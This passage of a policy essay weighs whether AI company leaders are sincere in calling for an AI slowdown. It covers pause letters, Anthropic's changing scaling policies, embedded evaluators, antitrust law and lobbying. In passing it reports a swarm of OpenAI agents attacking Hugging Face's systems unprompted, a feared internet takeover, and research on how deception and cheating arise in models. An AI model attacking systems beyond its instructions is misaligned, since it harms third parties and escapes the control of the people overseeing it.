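But the conditional defence justifies, at most, building the weapons. If a company makes a dangerous thing only because others would make it anyway, it needs enough income to keep up with them, and anything beyond that requires another justification. The Royal Commission proposed abolishing private profit on arms in wartime. Hansard records that when Noel-Baker asked in July 1937 whether the government had decided to accept this, Inskip answered that it had not. Carnegie waited until he had sold his business to give his profits away,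 but a company can cap its own profits, or give them away as they come in, without losing orders to a rival.

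## AI companies that ask for a slowdown

The heads of the leading AI companies ask for restraint while building AI, raising money and selling shares. Andrew Carnegie, by contrast, had already sold his steelworks when he gave $10 million to promote peace. Because the AI executives write a great deal, readers can compare each request with what its author was doing at the time.

### From OpenAI's beginnings to the scaling policy

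On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI and said they would obviously support regulation, but he did not suggest asking Google to slow down. Three months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The "better us than them" argument for building AI is therefore older than OpenAI, which he and Musk co-founded with others that December.

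OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Unlike a pledge to stop only if rivals do, this does not require the other project to stop. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it competes hard with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with safety as their stated purpose.

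On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, thirteen days after registering a new AI company, xAI. When he introduced the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no laboratory paused, and thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. Musk could sign the letter and start the company without contradicting himself, but xAI had no model close to GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped his rivals from training more powerful models while he caught up.

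Anthropic's founders faced what Amodei calls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". They decided that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry, through the Race to the Top. Their early record is mixed. Anthropic had a version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

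In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels with stricter precautions at each higher level. The company committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not take the precautions that a model's level required. This commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

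In October 2024, Anthropic revised its safety policy to take more account of rivals. If another developer passed a danger threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is the no-difference argument, but Anthropic also promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

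The third version, from February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

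Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, and Anthropic could say that it had expected governments to turn such policies into law by then. But competition was the most foreseeable reason it would want to break the promise. For more than two years Anthropic benefited from a reputation for unconditional restraint, and it adopted the conditional defence when restraint was about to become expensive.

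### Four positions in eleven months

In January 2026, in an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones "would simply keep going". He did think democracies could go slightly slower if export controls on chips held their rivals back.

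On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI work, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Felstead quotes the sentence closest to a conditional pledge, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, though an expectation is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also said that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that none of this existed.

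Anthropic argued in the same document that a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead. Gan's model suggests that this understates what one company could achieve.

By September, Amodei thought companies had to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons for going further than before. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

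He still thinks the 2023 letter made little sense, because nobody could have used the time. Studying 2023 models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more valuable now, because researchers can study how deception and cheating arise in today's models. This reasonably explains why he changed his mind about research. But the 2023 signatories also wanted time to set up regulators and auditors, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that the institutions needed for a pause were still missing.

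In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law with speed limits. This is more consistent with his September essay, which distinguished pacing from halting, than with the June document. It is odd to want the option of a pause if a pause is undesirable. Perhaps he means that a general halt would be undesirable now, but a short one might become necessary if AI began to improve itself too fast. He could clarify this by saying what would trigger a short halt.

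### What each company asks for

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five parts of Amodei's proposed law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. The law would also set a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and impose a general requirement to pace development.

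OpenAI published its own requests a few days before Amodei's September essay. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also said it would work for common international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman then said that pacing would not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be".

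Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction and that "the details need working through". In January he had told an interviewer at Davos that he thought he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz reports that this shocked the industry, because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his company's chief AI scientist had signed the employees' statement in July.

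| Company | Main request in autumn 2026 | Does it ask everyone to stop now? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A law with testing, evaluators and speed limits | No |
| OpenAI | National safety rules and shared criteria for slowing or stopping | No |
| Google DeepMind | Amodei's plan in outline, with details to follow | No |
| SpaceX | Agreement with Amodei | No |
| Meta | No coordinated slowdown | No |

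On 29 September, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Meta, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The accord does not limit the speed of AI development, so a company could keep all its commitments without slowing down.

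### What they did in the meantime

Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, about eight weeks after Amodei's call to slow down. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a test of real freelance projects, compared with about 21% for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. These releases are only weak evidence of insincerity, because companies plan and train such models months ahead. Releases in the second half of 2027 will be better evidence.

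The best evidence about Anthropic's speed comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. It reached this conclusion after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, during which Amodei published his September essay.

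The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Many of the tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real work.

Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the delay. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

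Six weeks is substantial compared with a rival's lead, but much less so compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic did nothing for six weeks of the year and worked at twice its old pace for the other 46, it would still make 77% more progress than in a full year at the old pace. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would make 24% more, and it would make slightly less only at the bottom of METR's range. The real delay affected one stage of one model while other research continued, so it probably reduced progress by less than a complete six-week stop would. Altman's phrase "slower than it otherwise could be" fits this kind of slowdown, in which a company can still go faster every year.

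Besides trying a 14-day wait, Anthropic had already declined in April to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model but could still use it internally.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public in November. Going public is compatible with pacing, but it adds owners who may lose money if the company slows down.

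In early December, Kaplan published Anthropic's work on measuring capabilities for pacing. He wrote that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26, so a speed limit written in the same terms could miss the models it was meant to slow. By publishing this, Anthropic has made it harder for itself to support a weak rule based on computing power as a form of pacing.

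### Who checks the companies

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that they leave the industry to police itself. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

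Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish the bank. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed.

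METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. A second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to call independent. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture sells services built on Claude, under a partnership from December 2025. Anthropic also says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the evaluation work over five years, and admits that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

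METR's findings are some evidence against capture. METR published them about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and in them it criticized the company's public risk report for understating the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

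Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Fear of a race and a desire to win it would justify this equally well, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

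For that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It has less control over what its embedded evaluators publish. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops and office space, and the company cannot veto their publications. It can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR can say whether it thinks the redactions are justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). If METR's next report is as heavily redacted as the last, those categories are broad.

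Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his June request for mandatory testing, and in a September essay he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. In November, two months after Karpf wrote, Amodei proposed a full law. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies that comply with it should not be protected from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.

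The charge that the proposals favour Anthropic is partly right. A rule requiring tests that Anthropic already runs would add little work for Anthropic and more for its competitors. But a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research would most hold back whichever company had the best model and used it most for research, which in late 2026 was plausibly Anthropic.

### Sacks, the prohibitionists and China

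David Sacks dared the companies to slow down on their own, but he also argued that a slowdown lets China catch up. If he is right about China, he was daring them to do something dangerous. A company that shared his view could sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to slow down alone.

People who want an outright ban think the companies ask for too little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that governments should jointly forbid anyone to build it. They think a company that slows down will still reach the same disaster, somewhat later. Amodei replies that careful work on existing models can make the risk very small. They therefore disagree about whether researchers can learn to control a much more capable system by studying weaker ones. If researchers can, a permanent ban would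 needlessly give up cures and economic growth, but otherwise the extra year or two that Amodei wants would achieve little.

Critics worried about China think the companies ask for too much. Amodei answers that the United States should slow down by no more than its lead, and should protect that lead with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz, who supports three chip bills that Amodei backs, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But Amodei's plan also calls for cooperation with China on safety, and China may be unwilling to cooperate with the government that is restricting its access to chips. Some cooperation is possible despite the controls. While they were in force, Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this requires much less of China than a limit on the pace of AI development would.

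In June, some sceptics thought the companies would never even endorse a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Musk would never slow down. Musk endorsed the idea three months later, but Giansiracusa may still be right about what Musk will do.

### Does antitrust law prevent a pause?

Felstead, an antitrust specialist at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks Amodei is right that some agreements face a legal difficulty. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. A pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors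 to stop developing and releasing products.

An agreement between AI companies to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its motive was safety and a court agreed to weigh its benefits against its harms. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids might lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts might be more lenient about a technology that could kill people who never bought it, but customers and state governments could sue before the companies knew whether courts would be lenient, and customers who won could collect three times their losses.

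The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a danger test pauses work on it, and others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger:

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate |
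| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High |
| A law requires the pause | Little or none |

To trust a pause, the two firms Fudenberg and Koh describe need to see each other's progress and be able to punish a breach. Written rules for doing this would be legally dangerous because a prosecutor would treat them as proof of an agreement.

Even so, antitrust law prevents much less than the companies sometimes suggest. It doesn't stop one company from slowing down, so it is no answer to Sacks. Competitors may also behave alike, as long as each decides independently. And the Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrain trade. The companies could therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory 90-day wait.

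The companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement. The department will say in advance whether it intends to challenge the agreement, although its answer doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. By June it had opened a joint inquiry with the Federal Trade Commission into its guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for safety work. In 2020 the government sponsored an agreement that let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic and gave them a legal defence against antitrust claims. Antitrust law gives the companies good reason to want the government involved in a joint pause, but it hardly justifies doing nothing until the government joins.

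### What the companies lobby for

A company's lobbying is a better test of its sincerity than its essays are, and the lobbying record is mixed. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend a safety bill, SB 1047, so that the state could not enforce the rules before harm had occurred. After the legislators changed the bill, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

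Two years later, Amodei explained that safety advocates had asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws, which were "not enough" but seemed to be all that politicians would accept. This may well be true of Congress in 2024, but it is a weaker explanation for SB 1047, since both houses of California's legislature passed that bill.

A leaked text shows more of what Anthropic wanted from Congress. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Amodei defended the company's record against a critic in December 2026. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that its clause overriding state laws was too broad. In public, he had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and in November 2026 he wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. The private text was therefore weaker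 than his public position on state laws, an issue that matters a good deal to AI companies.

This is less damaging than the ExxonMobil recording. Amodei acknowledged the mistake himself, and said that Anthropic would support all five parts of his November proposal in state and federal bills and that this would soon be clear. Legislators can check this by seeing whether Anthropic uses its money and influence to support the speed limit, or only the parts it already complies with.

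OpenAI's position is less clear. Its September post supported state safety laws, but its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group founded in 2025 to oppose them. He gave the money personally, so the donation doesn't prove what the company wants. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

There is much less evidence for judging Google DeepMind and SpaceX. Hassabis and Musk agreed with an essay, but their agreement doesn't commit either of them to a date or a limit. Musk has now endorsed a slowdown twice while building AI, and he used the months after the first endorsement to catch up. This time his company is one of the four he would be slowing. Without waiting for anyone else, it can give evaluators the access that Anthropic gave METR.
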